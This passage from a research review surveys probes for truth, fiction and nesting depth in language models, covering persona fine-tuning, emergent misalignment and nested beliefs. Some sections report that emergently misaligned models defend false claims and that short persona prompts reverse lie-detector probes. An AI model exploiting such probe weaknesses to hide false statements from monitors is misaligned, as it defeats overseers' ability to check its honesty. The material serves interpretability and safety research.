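| fine-tuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The persona row covers era-believed statements. In the emergent misalignment row, the shift is the average for the two atrocity categories, while the other figures cover false claims from all 13 categories. Qwen 3 8B showed the same contrast, with shifts of 0.04 and 0.15. The probe results for Open Character Training fell in between, but its Llama models defended 62.3% of era-believed claims, slightly higher than the share of its own claims that the misaligned model defended.

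The contrast could partly reflect differences in training data and claims. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained an Ada Lovelace persona on as many examples as the misaligned models, the misaligned Llama still shifted more than the Lovelace one (0.44 against 0.17, with about 7,000 examples each). With 4,000 examples, the two Qwen models hardly shifted.

The defence rates are also hard to interpret. The misaligned models defended false claims in every category, including the harmless controls, so they may have become less likely to retract any claim. The fine-tuned Darwin, on the other hand, backed down about the aether, saying he was no physicist. His training prompt described him as modest and ready to admit uncertainty, so retracting a claim could be part of the role. But modesty can't be the whole explanation, because the persona models defended 64.9% of era-true claims and only 0.5% of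 era-false ones.

At layer 30, giving Llama a persona through a system prompt lowered the average truth score of every category tested. Scores fell by 2.38 on the probe's original scale for simple facts, 1.99 for absurd falsehoods and 0.91 for era-believed statements. This may be closer to a frame signal than any of the shifts above, because a signal for "not asserted as real" might lower scores for both true and false statements. The margin score would hide most of such a drop. However, a longer prompt might also lower all the scores, and layer 30 is a poor layer for this test because the truth probe did no better than chance there at telling true statements from false ones in chat format.

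### What the persona would say and what is true

Sturgeon and colleagues trained another linear probe to separate era-believed statements from era-false ones. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction, so the two were almost exactly perpendicular. Moving an activation along either direction would leave its score on the other nearly unchanged.

This suggests that Llama doesn't represent "Darwin would accept this" as a weaker form of "this is true". If it did, the truth direction would have helped to separate the two categories, and the cosine should have been clearly positive. The average truth scores support the same conclusion. They were 0.41 for era-true statements, −1.10 for era-believed ones and −0.97 for era-false ones, so the truth probe didn't score the errors of the persona's time higher than other false statements.

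Perpendicular directions are not evidence of a special mechanism for separating role from truth, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Sturgeon and colleagues give about 0.023 as a typical cosine between random directions. Two perpendicular probes can also produce correlated scores, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction of high variation may overlap with both probes.

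It is also uncertain whether the second probe detects endorsement. The instructions to Claude specified superseded theories and old medical errors for the era-believed statements, and invented claims and already debunked misconceptions for the era-false ones. A probe could separate the two sets by detecting famous mistakes, regardless of the persona. A better test would keep the sentence and change the persona. "The Sun orbits the Earth" is era-false for Darwin but should be era-believed for Ibn al-Haytham, an eleventh-century scholar who is also among the personas. A probe for endorsement should score the sentence higher when Llama plays Ibn al-Haytham than when it plays Darwin.

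The same design would work for fiction, with "true in the story" in place of "the persona would accept it". "Oren keeps a lighthouse" is true in his story but not in the world, and "ice floats" is presumably true in both. A successful probe would separate claims that are true in a story from claims that aren't. It would not be a fiction probe, because both kinds of claim can appear at depth 1, for example when a character lies.

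### Do the two results conflict?

Both research groups explain their results by role-play, although the results point in opposite directions. Lampinen and colleagues found that the truth direction reversed, which they attribute to the role the model is playing. Sturgeon and colleagues found almost no change, which they take as a sign that role-play is shallow. "The model is playing a role" is therefore too vague to predict what will happen to a truth probe. The experiments differ in several ways that might help predict this.

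| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Source of the role | a conversation in which the model makes the claims | a prompt, biographical examples or fine-tuning |
| Claims | consciousness and chakras | historical errors |
| Probe training | answers in chat format, including opposite day | plain true and false statements |
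| Activation | at "yes" or "no", in the model's turn | at the end of a statement, in the user's turn |
| Result | false answers scored above true ones | persona fine-tuning moved false claims 5% of the way towards true ones |

Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements from the user's turn to the model's turn made no significant difference, though it could have mattered a great deal because the persona doesn't say what is in the user's turn. The topics could also matter, since Gemma's confidence was lower to begin with on consciousness and chakras, while the aether is a textbook example of a discarded theory.

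How the probe is trained matters at least as much, according to an experiment by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B with 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They paired the same persona prompt with a true and a false answer to the same question, so the label couldn't be predicted from the prompt alone, and ran probes from earlier research on both answers.

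On Llama, one lie detector had separated true answers under an ordinary prompt from false answers under a persona prompt with an AUROC of 0.90, but its AUROC fell to 0.33 in this test. A persona prompt of about a sentence was enough to reverse it, without a long conversation. A new probe by von Klinski and colleagues, whose training data included questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, much like opposite day, scored 0.976 on the same answers. A reversal can therefore depend on the probe, even when the model and the text are the same. The model alone can't explain the conflict either, because the new probe never fell below 0.90 on Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues used.

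The same study found a confound that might explain the difference between role-play and stories. When the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the incorrect answer followed it, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception usually gave reversed scores elsewhere. These probes had partly learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. In a role-play, the true answer often breaks character, but after a finished story the user asks an ordinary question and the true answer violates no instruction. The scores of a probe that detects instruction-following would therefore reverse in the role-play and stay stable after the story, whether or not the model represents fiction.

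Opposite-day training should have reduced this problem for Lampinen and colleagues, but it covered only one kind of instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues found a probe that passed all three of their confound tests on Gemma 4 31B and still scored 0.171 on the persona answers. Nobody seems to have run their new probe on the chakras conversation. If it stayed accurate there, the older direction probably caused the reversal. If it reversed too, the more likely cause would be something about a long conversation, such as the model's repeated commitment to the claims. However, the new probe did worst on the fictional personas in both model families.

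### Using a fiction probe later in a conversation

A fiction probe trained on the first message of a conversation might fail on the tenth in more than one way. The persona results suggest that one possibility is that all its scores shift together. Suppose the probe labels a passage fiction if it scores above a cut-off of 0, and a story scores 1.5 and a factual passage −1.5. If both scores are 2 lower by the tenth message, the probe labels both passages factual. The story still scores higher, so the AUROC doesn't change, and a new cut-off fixes the problem.

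Changing the cut-off cannot fix a reversal like the one in the role-play conversations. If factual passages scored above stories, the AUROC would fall below 0.5. Researchers should report AUROC separately for each point in the conversation, since an average over all points could hide a reversal at one of them.

The best layer may also change with the format. The truth probe that Sturgeon and colleagues trained on plain statements reached an AUROC of 0.92 on chat-formatted statements at layer 56 of Llama, but performed at chance from layer 24 to layer 30. Fine-tuning can require a new probe. The cosine similarity between the truth directions before and after training was about 0.97 for ordinary persona fine-tuning, but 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 on average for Open Character Training.

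Finally, a probe's direction may depend on where in a conversation it is trained. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studied probes that detect whether a user has given enough information for an answer. Directions learned from longer conversations were 57° to 81° away from anything the single-message probes had learned. Position in the conversation alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.934, so a fair comparison uses conversations at the same turn. In that comparison, the single-message probes scored 0.51 to 0.79, and probes trained on conversations scored 0.76 to 0.86.

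A fiction probe that works on an opening story could therefore fail on a role-play ten turns later for either of two reasons. The model may represent role-play differently from stories, or its direction for stories may have changed by then. Testing the probe on a new story at that later turn would distinguish these, because the probe should fail there only if the direction has changed.

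## Do language models represent nesting depth of any kind?

The studies so far deal with one frame at a time, but a depth probe can only work if the model represents frames inside frames. Nesting depth is easier to study in brackets, clauses and proofs, because formal rules determine it without any judgment about whether a narrator still vouches for the content. If models represented depth in none of these structures, finding it in nested stories would be surprising. Positive results are harder to generalize to stories, because brackets mark every change of depth in the text and stories may not.

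### Brackets

Researchers first found depth signals in recurrent networks, the standard language models before transformers. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), who presented *LSTMVis*, a tool for visualising the memory of these networks, treated it as established that the networks can count parentheses and match quotation marks, as the quotation cell does. They considered it unclear whether the networks also learn phrases or grammar.

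Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, trained LSTM networks on *Wall Street Journal* sentences with brackets around every phrase, which the networks had to predict along with the words. One coordinate of the network's memory had a correlation of 0.9978 with the number of open brackets. The best correlation was 0.9969 in a network that was given only the brackets, and 0.9995 in one trained on programs in Lisp, a programming language that uses many brackets.

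A coordinate c of the memory changes at each token t according to

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + u_t

where f_t is the share of the old value that the network keeps and u_t is what the current token adds. After training, f_t was mostly close to 1, and in the depth coordinate u_t was close to either +1 or −1. An opening bracket therefore moved the coordinate one step in one direction, and a closing bracket moved it one step back. On "( ( ) )", such a counter goes through 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

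Counting open brackets made the next token much easier to predict here, because a sentence ended exactly when all its brackets had closed. The networks predicted these endings almost perfectly. An exact count is less useful in a story, where few words depend on whether two or three frames are open. When Shibata and colleagues trained a network on the raw newspaper text, its memory still correlated with the nesting depth of verb phrases, but less strongly.

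Unlike LSTMs, transformers have no memory coordinate that passes from one token to the next, so they have to compute the depth at each token by attending to earlier ones. The LSTM results show that training a model to predict the next token can produce a depth counter, but they don't show that transformers have one.

### Counters and stacks

A counter stores only the number of open levels, while a stack stores what each level is. The newest level is on top of the stack, and closing it reveals the one below. With two kinds of bracket, the number of open levels is not enough to determine which kind must close next.

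| Text so far | Counter | Stack, newest last | Bracket that must close next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( [ | 2 | round, square | ] |
| [ ( | 2 | square, round | ) |
| ( [ ] | 1 | round | ) |

The counter has the same value in the first two rows, although a different bracket has to close next in each. Separate counters for round and square brackets wouldn't distinguish the rows either, because both rows have one open bracket of each kind.

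Shibata and colleagues also used brackets labelled by phrase type, such as noun phrase or verb phrase. No single coordinate tracked the depth of one type perfectly, but a weighted sum of coordinates correlated at 0.995 with the nesting depth of verb phrases. The networks rarely confused one type of closing bracket with another, which a single counter could not do. But they may not have needed a stack, because English grammar makes some phrase orders much more common than others.

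In the lighthouse example, depth is 1 both when Oren puts down his pen and when the narrator supposes that the school bell had rung ten minutes later. A counter has the same value at both points, so a model with only a counter couldn't tell whether to go on writing about Oren or the school. A perfect depth probe would therefore show only that the model has the equivalent of a counter.

Conversely, a model could represent "Oren's story" and "the play" as separate contexts and track which one is inside the other without ever computing that the nesting depth is 2. A depth probe might then fail on a model that handles nested stories correctly.

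### Nested clauses

Subject-verb agreement can be used to test whether a model remembers the content of each level. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the plural "boys" goes with "know" and the singular "father" goes with "watches". A reader has to remember both subjects at once.

Earlier work had found that only two of an English LSTM's 1,300 units carried grammatical number over long distances, one for singular subjects and one for plural. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) predicted that the outer subject of a nested sentence would take up this limited capacity, leaving none for the inner subject. They found similar units in an Italian LSTM. As predicted, the network handled agreement on the outer verb but did worse than chance on the inner verb when other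 words separated it from its subject. Italian speakers also made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed above chance.

A model with no information about the inner subject would guess correctly about half the time. A score below chance means the network made systematic errors, which fits a memory that holds only one subject rather than a stack.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues reported a similar failure in transformers in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022). Lampinen replied in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024) that the comparison with people was unfair, because the people had received instructions and extensive practice and the models had received neither. When Lampinen put a few example sentences in the prompt, large models outperformed the people, even on sentences nested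 more deeply than those the people had seen. His reanalysis of the human data suggests that people may also perform near chance on the hardest sentences at first.

Lampinen's reply weakens the case that transformers can't handle nesting, but it concerns which verb form a model prefers, so it doesn't show that the model's activations contain a depth signal. If a depth probe fails on isolated passages of fiction, the reply also gives researchers a reason to try it again after a prompt that contains other nested stories.

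### Depth in the parse tree

A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The mouse that the cat chases moves", the main verb "moves" is the root, with depth 0. "Mouse" depends on "moves" and has depth 1, "chases" depends on "mouse" and has depth 2, and "cat" depends on "chases" and has depth 3.

Hewitt and Manning introduced a probe for this kind of depth in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). They multiplied a word's activation h by a matrix B, which projects it into a smaller space, and used the squared length of the result as the predicted depth:

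depth ≈ ‖Bh‖²

Training adjusts B to make these squared lengths as close as possible to the true depths. For example, if B turned the activation for "chases" into (1.2, 0.8), the predicted depth would be 1.2² + 0.8² = 2.08.

This probe is more flexible than an ordinary linear regression because it uses a squared length. Suppose each step down the tree adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of their sum then grows by 1 at each step, whichever directions the vectors point in. A probe of this form could detect the depth of nested frames even if activations did not increase with depth along any single direction.

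A companion probe uses the squared distance between two words' projections to predict how many links separate them. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) reassessed this distance probe and a later extension of it, so their results are only indirect evidence about the depth probe. They trained both probes on layer-16 activations from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using 11,827 sentences from an annotated collection of web text. They then measured how often the probes recovered a true link between two words in held-out sentences and in 80,000 artificial ones.

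Accuracy hardly depended on how predictable the words were, so the probes weren't just detecting surprising words. Accuracy fell steeply as the number of words between the two ends of a link increased. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link the verb to "cat" as well as "mouse".

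Accuracy also fell with depth. For links at depth 10, the trained probe did no better than distances between the raw activations. But in sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probe did best on the deepest pair, "fox" and "protects", because word distance mattered more than depth and these two words are the closest together. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which may have biased the probe towards short links. They add that the models themselves may represent some sentences badly.

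In nested stories, a probe could similarly appear to measure depth when it is detecting how recently a frame began, because the innermost frame is always the one that opened most recently. Researchers can prevent this by including long passages at depth 3 and short ones at depth 1, and by varying how far the probed sentence is from the start of its frame.

Even a perfect parse-tree probe wouldn't measure frame depth, because parse depth resets to 0 in every sentence. In "Ice has closed the channel", the verb "closed" is the root, although the sentence is inside a quotation, a play and a story. The two kinds of depth rise together in indirect speech, as in "The pilot said that the sailor claimed that ice had closed the channel". To separate them, a researcher could compare that sentence with "The pilot knew that the sailor had noticed that ice had closed the channel", which has the same grammatical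 nesting but opens no frames.

### Depth in reasoning

Two studies from 2026 looked for representations of depth in models doing tasks that require several steps of reasoning. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models a small tree of numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path through two or three of them. The trees had one or two levels below the root, and a node's depth was its number of steps from the root. Dawes and colleagues saved the activation at every node in the model's answer and reduced it to the 10 coordinates that captured most of the variation. They then predicted depth from these coordinates with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights.

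The table compares the models' accuracy on the task with the correlation between predicted and true depth at the best layer.

| Model | Fully correct paths | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 22.7% | 0.39 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 70.5% | 0.42 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 88.5% | 0.37 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat 1.8B | 2.5% | 0.21 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat 7B | 7.1% | 0.30 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat 14B | 17.9% | 0.34 |

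Even a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 17% of the variance, though Dawes and colleagues describe depth as well reconstructed. The correlations were low partly because they kept only 10 coordinates, and they rose when more were kept. Probes trained on the small trees also transferred poorly to trees with three or four levels, where the correlation was about 0.2 to 0.3 in the largest reasoning model. The prompts contained a drawing of the tree, so the probe may have detected which line of the drawing a node was on. The baseline, which shuffled the nodes, doesn't rule this out.

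Correlations were stronger in two other tasks with the 14-billion-parameter models. In written solutions to school mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.49 for the reasoning model and 0.52 for the chat model. Depth here was a step's position in a network of dependencies between steps, which another language model had labeled. Later steps in a solution tend to be deeper in this network, so a probe could achieve part of the correlation by detecting how far into the solution a step comes. On questions about leaves and common ancestors in larger collections of trees, the reasoning model's depth correlation reached 0.91.

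Dawes and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information by removing the probe's directions from the activations and having the models answer again. On the trees, accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the main directions of variation in the model's reasoning. But they removed the depth direction together with five directions for the distance between nodes, so the loss can't be attributed to depth specifically.

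Removing depth separately on the mathematics problems made the reasoning model lose 3.02% of its correct answers, compared with 2.75% for removing random directions. It had originally solved about 364 of 400 problems, so the difference is one answer. The chat model lost 18.4%, compared with 6.2% for random directions. This larger gap is better evidence that depth matters, although the chat model was also more sensitive to any kind of damage.

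In *From Chains to DAGs*, Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026) used short logical proofs represented as directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), which are networks of arrows without loops. The arrows run from premises to conclusions. In one example, the model reads that Fiona is cold, along with rules from which it follows that she is green, then young, smart, red and finally nice. "Fiona is cold" has depth 0 and "Fiona is nice" has depth 5. When a statement contributes to the conclusion by several routes, the longest route determines its depth.

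Zhong and colleagues gave each model the full list of facts and rules, followed by one statement from the proof. They averaged the activations over the tokens of that statement to get a vector z, and used w·z as its depth score. To train w, they took pairs of statements one step apart and minimised

log(1 + e^(−(s_deep − s_shallow)))

where s_deep and s_shallow are the scores of the deeper and the shallower statement. The loss is small when the deeper statement scores much higher, so the probe learns to put statements in order rather than to predict an exact number.

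Zhong and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four models from other families. The probe's depth order was most accurate in the middle layers and improved with model size. In Qwen3-14B, the probe did far better than probes trained on activations from the statement alone, on word frequencies or on shuffled labels. The depth order tended to be better for proofs that the model went on to solve than for those it failed, but the two groups overlapped a lot. They did not test the direction's effect by removing it or in any other way.

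The format of these statements is a useful model for a fiction dataset. "Fiona is cold" and "Fiona is nice" have the same length and grammar, so a probe can't use those cues to infer their depth. However, "Fiona is cold" appears word for word among the facts, and the five conclusions don't. A probe that detected only this repetition would have a rank correlation of 0.65 with depth in the Fiona example, even though it couldn't tell any of the conclusions apart. None of the three baselines tests for this. A depth probe that detects only whether a frame is present has the same weakness.

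Repetition can't explain all of the probe's results, because the probe was also good at distinguishing the final conclusion from the rest of the proof. This is some evidence for a graded signal in transformers. But the signal measures how far a statement lies along a chain of inference, and every statement in the chain is a plain assertion, so the result doesn't show that the models represent one context as lying inside another.

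### Beliefs about beliefs

Nested beliefs are closer to nested stories, since each "thinks that" opens a frame. The belief probes described earlier concern only what one character thinks, but tests of higher-order theory of mind, the ability to reason about beliefs about beliefs, include questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" This would count as a fourth-order question on most benchmarks because it names four beliefs.

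*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this label often overstates how much reasoning a question requires. If all four people watch someone move the cake and know that the others are watching, a reader can answer correctly from that one event while ignoring three of the four beliefs.

To measure this, they cut the question off after each person in turn and find the latest event that settles each shortened version. The effective order is the number of different events:

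r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}|

where k is the number of people named and s_j is the event that settles the question when it stops after person j. Suppose Amy and Ben both see the cake go into the fridge. Ben leaves, and Amy moves the cake to a cupboard. The move settles where Amy thinks the cake is, but the earlier event settles where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is. The second-order question therefore has an effective order of 2. If Amy hadn't moved the cake, the effective order would be 1.

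You and colleagues calculated the effective order of the most deeply nested questions in three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Beliefs named | Average effective order | Questions that need a separate event for every belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

For 85% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, the correct answer was the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. A model could score well on these questions without following the nesting.

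They then wrote a benchmark, HopToM, in which every belief in the main questions has its own event. Four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones when they answered directly. People averaged only 33.3% over all orders, but they couldn't reread the stories. The models did much better with extended reasoning, scoring 60.5% on the fourth-order questions in the prose stories, so they can evidently work through many of these questions step by step.

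The mistakes were often answers to a less deeply nested version of the question. At fourth order, this was true of 75% of wrong answers from Gemma 4 31B and 50% of those from Qwen3-32B. To find out which paragraphs the answers depended on, You et al. blocked the models' attention to one paragraph at a time. When an answer was correct, blocking the paragraph that settled the full question made it at least 100,000 times less probable, while blocking the paragraphs that settled the less nested versions had much less effect. When a model had mistakenly answered a less nested version, blocking the paragraph that settled that version usually had the largest effect.

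These experiments test which evidence a model retrieves, not whether it has a depth signal. The models may not need one to answer correctly, because they seem to have found the right event without relying heavily on the events for the levels in between. A correct answer to a question with four nested beliefs therefore isn't evidence that the model counted four levels.

In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on first-order questions only. When a question had three possible answers, their main model averaged 56% to 79% on second-order questions and 46% to 69% on third-order ones, depending on the complexity of the scene. These scores are well above the 33% expected from guessing. But the same caution applies, because a network that ignored the outer beliefs and answered a first-order question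 would also do better than guessing on questions where the two answers coincide.

### Labels for nested stories

A nested story can have more frames than a reader needs to keep apart. In "The pilot said that a sailor had said that a fisherman had said that the channel was closed", the last clause has depth 3, but the text contains only one claim about the channel, so a model can follow it without distinguishing the three speakers.

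Suppose the pilot in Oren's play is lying. The pilot says the channel is closed, but in the play it is open, and in the story about Oren it doesn't exist, because Oren's lighthouse stands on the open sea. A model has to track these levels separately to continue the text correctly once the pilot stops speaking or the play ends.

Both passages have depth 3 by the definition used here and should keep that label. A researcher should also record how many of the open frames differ in what is true of the same thing, which is 1 in the first passage and 3 in the second. If a depth probe fails only on passages like the first, the reason may be that the model doesn't need to represent the levels there. Failure on passages like the second would be stronger evidence against a depth signal, provided the model can answer questions about what is true at each level.

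## Can depth of fiction be told apart from the presence of fiction?

As of October 2026, no published study seems to probe a language model for the depth of nested fiction, whether the frames are stories within stories, dreams, plays within plays or stacked hypotheticals. The closest work, by Liu and colleagues and in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, measures other properties. A 2026 survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, explains the distinction between narrators outside a story world and narrators inside it, which is close to the distinction between depth 0 and depth 1, but it doesn't measure it. Until someone runs such a study, we can approach the question only through arithmetic and experimental design, so the example texts and scores here are invented.

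### How well presence alone predicts depth

In a dataset where depths 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, the average depth is 1.5. A signal P that is 0 in plain assertion and 1 inside one or more frames has an average of 0.75. The table shows how far each value of depth and P lies from its average.

| Depth | P | Depth − 1.5 | P − 0.75 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 | 1.125 |
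| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The products average 0.375, which is the covariance of depth and P. The squared deviations average 1.25 for depth and 0.1875 for P, so the correlation is

r = 0.375 / √(1.25 × 0.1875) = 0.77

A linear regression on P explains 60% of the variance in depth, which is the square of r. It predicts 0 for plain text and 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3, for everything else. It is therefore correct at depths 0 and 2 and off by one at depths 1 and 3.

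A four-way classifier that uses only P labels all the plain texts correctly, and they make up a quarter of the dataset. It can't tell the other texts apart, so the best it can do is give them all the same depth, which is right for a third of them:

accuracy = 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2

Guessing among the four depths would give 25%. A probe that only has to order two texts of different depths would also look successful using P alone. P determines the order for three of the six possible pairs of depths, and guessing gets half of the rest right, for a total of 75%.

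Adding deeper texts only slowly reduces the correlation between depth and P, the presence of fiction. If the depths run from 0 to K and are equally common, P explains 3/(K + 2) of the variance in depth, which is 75% for K = 2, 60% for K = 3 and 25% for K = 10. Using naturally occurring texts would make the problem worse, because deep nesting is rare. If 50% of passages had depth 0, 40% depth 1, 8% depth 2 and 2% depth 3, a classifier using only P could answer 0 for nonfiction and 1 for fiction and be right for 90% of passages.

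Leaving out the plain texts separates depth from presence. Among texts of depth 1, 2 and 3, P is always 1, so it explains none of the variance in depth. A three-way classifier based on P is right a third of the time, the same as guessing. Any study of nesting depth should report this test first. Researchers should test the original probe on the framed texts and also train a new one on them, because a probe trained on all four depths may mostly learn the easy distinction between depth 0 and the rest.

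A probe that scores above chance on framed texts must be using more than a yes-or-no signal for fiction, but it may not be detecting depth, because many other things also increase with each new frame.

### Cues that grow with depth

Every frame needs some words to introduce it. If a plain passage has 40 tokens and each frame adds an introduction of 12, a passage of depth d has

length = 40 + 12d

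tokens, which gives 40, 52, 64 and 76. Depth is then exactly (length − 40)/12. Leaving out the plain texts doesn't help here, because length also predicts depth perfectly among the other three. A probe that detected only length would pass the first test with an R² of 1.

Such a probe is a realistic possibility. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. A linear regression on the activations after the first layer predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. In a passage written as one paragraph, that number is the length of the passage so far. The lines in the study were no longer than 150 characters, roughly the length of the shortest passage in the example, so the signal may be less precise in longer passages.

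Even much simpler representations contain some information about length. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), classifiers given only the average of a sentence's word vectors predicted the right length category 45% to 65% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. This surprised the researchers, since averaging would seem to remove information about length.

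Length is only one of the cues to depth. A text of depth 3 usually has three introducing verbs, such as "told", "dreamed" or "imagined", and three tellers with names or titles. Its last sentence is further from the opening than in a shallower text, and more of its words lie inside frames.

A linear probe could also predict depth from the kinds of frame in a text. For a story that contains a hypothetical that contains a quotation, a model might have three yes-or-no signals, one for each kind of frame. The earlier evidence that different kinds have partly separate directions makes this plausible. The probe could add up the three signals and get 3. It would predict depth perfectly on such texts even if the model represented neither the number of frames nor which frame was inside which.

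A design that removes some cues can introduce new ones. In the HopToM benchmark by You and colleagues, the events that determine the inner beliefs come earlier in the story. Accuracy rose from fourth-order to fifth-order questions, from 32.5% to 36.0% for GPT-6 Sol and from 16.0% to 21.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. You and colleagues suggest that a model could get some of the deepest questions right just by naming an early location.

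### A dataset that separates depth from these cues

In the table below, every text ends with the same sentence, and the probe uses the activation at its full stop.

| Text | Words | Frames opened | Depth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara told a story about a port. The harbour was empty. | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Mara grew up by the sea, and on Friday, after supper with friends at her brother's new flat in Hull, she told a story about a port. The harbour was empty. | 31 | 1 | 1 |
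| Mara told a story about a sailor. The sailor slept. Mara told a story about a queen. The queen slept. Mara told a story about a port. The harbour was empty. | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Mara told a story about an old sailor. The sailor told a story about a queen. The queen slept. The sailor told a story about a port. The harbour was empty. | 31 | 3 | 2 |
| On Friday Mara told a story about a sailor. One night the sailor told a story about a queen. The queen told a story about a port. The harbour was empty. | 31 | 3 | 3 |
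| Mara told a story about a sailor. The sailor slept. Mara told a story about a queen. The queen slept. Afterwards Mara walked to the old port. The harbour was empty. | 31 | 2 | 0 |

The first two texts have the same depth but very different lengths, so a probe that detects length would give them different scores. The most useful comparison is between the texts of depth 1, 2 and 3 that open three frames, because they have the same length, the same number of introducing verbs and the same last ten words. Their depth depends on whether Mara, the sailor in Mara's story, or the queen in the sailor's story tells the last story. A probe that counts the frames opened so far would give all three the same score. The last text returns to plain assertion after two stories, so it would show whether a probe responds to any fiction earlier in the passage.

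A full dataset would match lengths in the model's tokens rather than in words. It would also need several lengths, because if every passage had 76 tokens, length couldn't predict depth, but researchers couldn't check whether the probe's score changes with length. In the 40 + 12d example, they could pad the passages so that each depth appears at 76, 88, 100 and 112 tokens, which would make the correlation between length and depth 0. Some of the padding should come before the first frame and some inside the innermost one, so that the distance from the start of the frame also varies.

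Diego-Simón and colleagues separated distance from depth in a similar way in their study of syntax. They padded simple sentences with adverbs, and they also increased the number of nested clauses from one to three while measuring the innermost subject and verb, which were always adjacent. Accuracy still fell, so distance can't explain the whole effect of nesting.

Removing the correlation with length may leave other surface cues. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, tested whether sentence representations contain the depth of the parse tree. Because longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, they sampled sentences so that length and depth were not correlated. A classifier that used only length was right 18.1% of the time, barely better than the 17.9% from always guessing the most common depth. But a classifier based on word frequencies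 still reached 24.1%, and one based on averaged word vectors did well above chance.

The texts about Mara have the same weakness. Among the three texts that open three frames, "slept" appears twice at depth 1, once at depth 2 and never at depth 3, so a word-count classifier could predict the depth from this word alone. More varied sentences would remove this cue, but the number of times each teller's name appears would remain one.

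A stricter set of texts can make word counts useless. Each text has two sentences, such as "Mara told a story in which Ivo told a story in which Lena told a story. In Ivo's story, the harbour was empty." The three names can appear in six orders, and the second sentence can mention any of the three, which gives 18 texts, six at each depth. The six texts whose second sentence mentions Ivo contain the same words, but Ivo is the outermost teller in two of them, the middle one in two and the innermost one in two. A word-count classifier must assign all six the same depth, so it can get at most two right, which is no better than chance.

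Word order could still reveal depth, because the innermost teller is always named last in the first sentence. Half of the texts should use a reversed wording, such as "Lena told a story inside one that Ivo told inside one that Mara told". The middle name has depth 2 in both wordings, so picking out depth 2 proves little. Distinguishing depth 1 from depth 3 is more informative, since each now belongs to the first name as often as to the last.

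These texts contain only stories, so the dataset also needs other kinds of frame. Four kinds (story, hypothetical, quotation and simulation), with repeats allowed, give 4 arrangements at depth 1, 16 at depth 2 and 64 at depth 3. Each kind is innermost in a quarter of the arrangements at every depth. This balance matters because the kind of frame may itself change a model's activations, as the contrast between stories and role-play in experiments by Lampinen and colleagues suggests. The repeats matter just as much because they help detect a probe that only adds up one signal for each kind present, which would give a story within a story within a story a score of 1 instead of 3.

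You et al. planned who would know what before they wrote any story, produced ten variants of each of ten plans, and wrote each variant as both a narrative and a dialogue. A depth dataset could follow the same procedure, starting from a plan of where each frame opens and closes. But a random split would then put near-copies of the same text in both the training and test sets. Some plans and wordings should therefore be reserved for testing, for example by keeping every text that introduces a story with "told" out of training.

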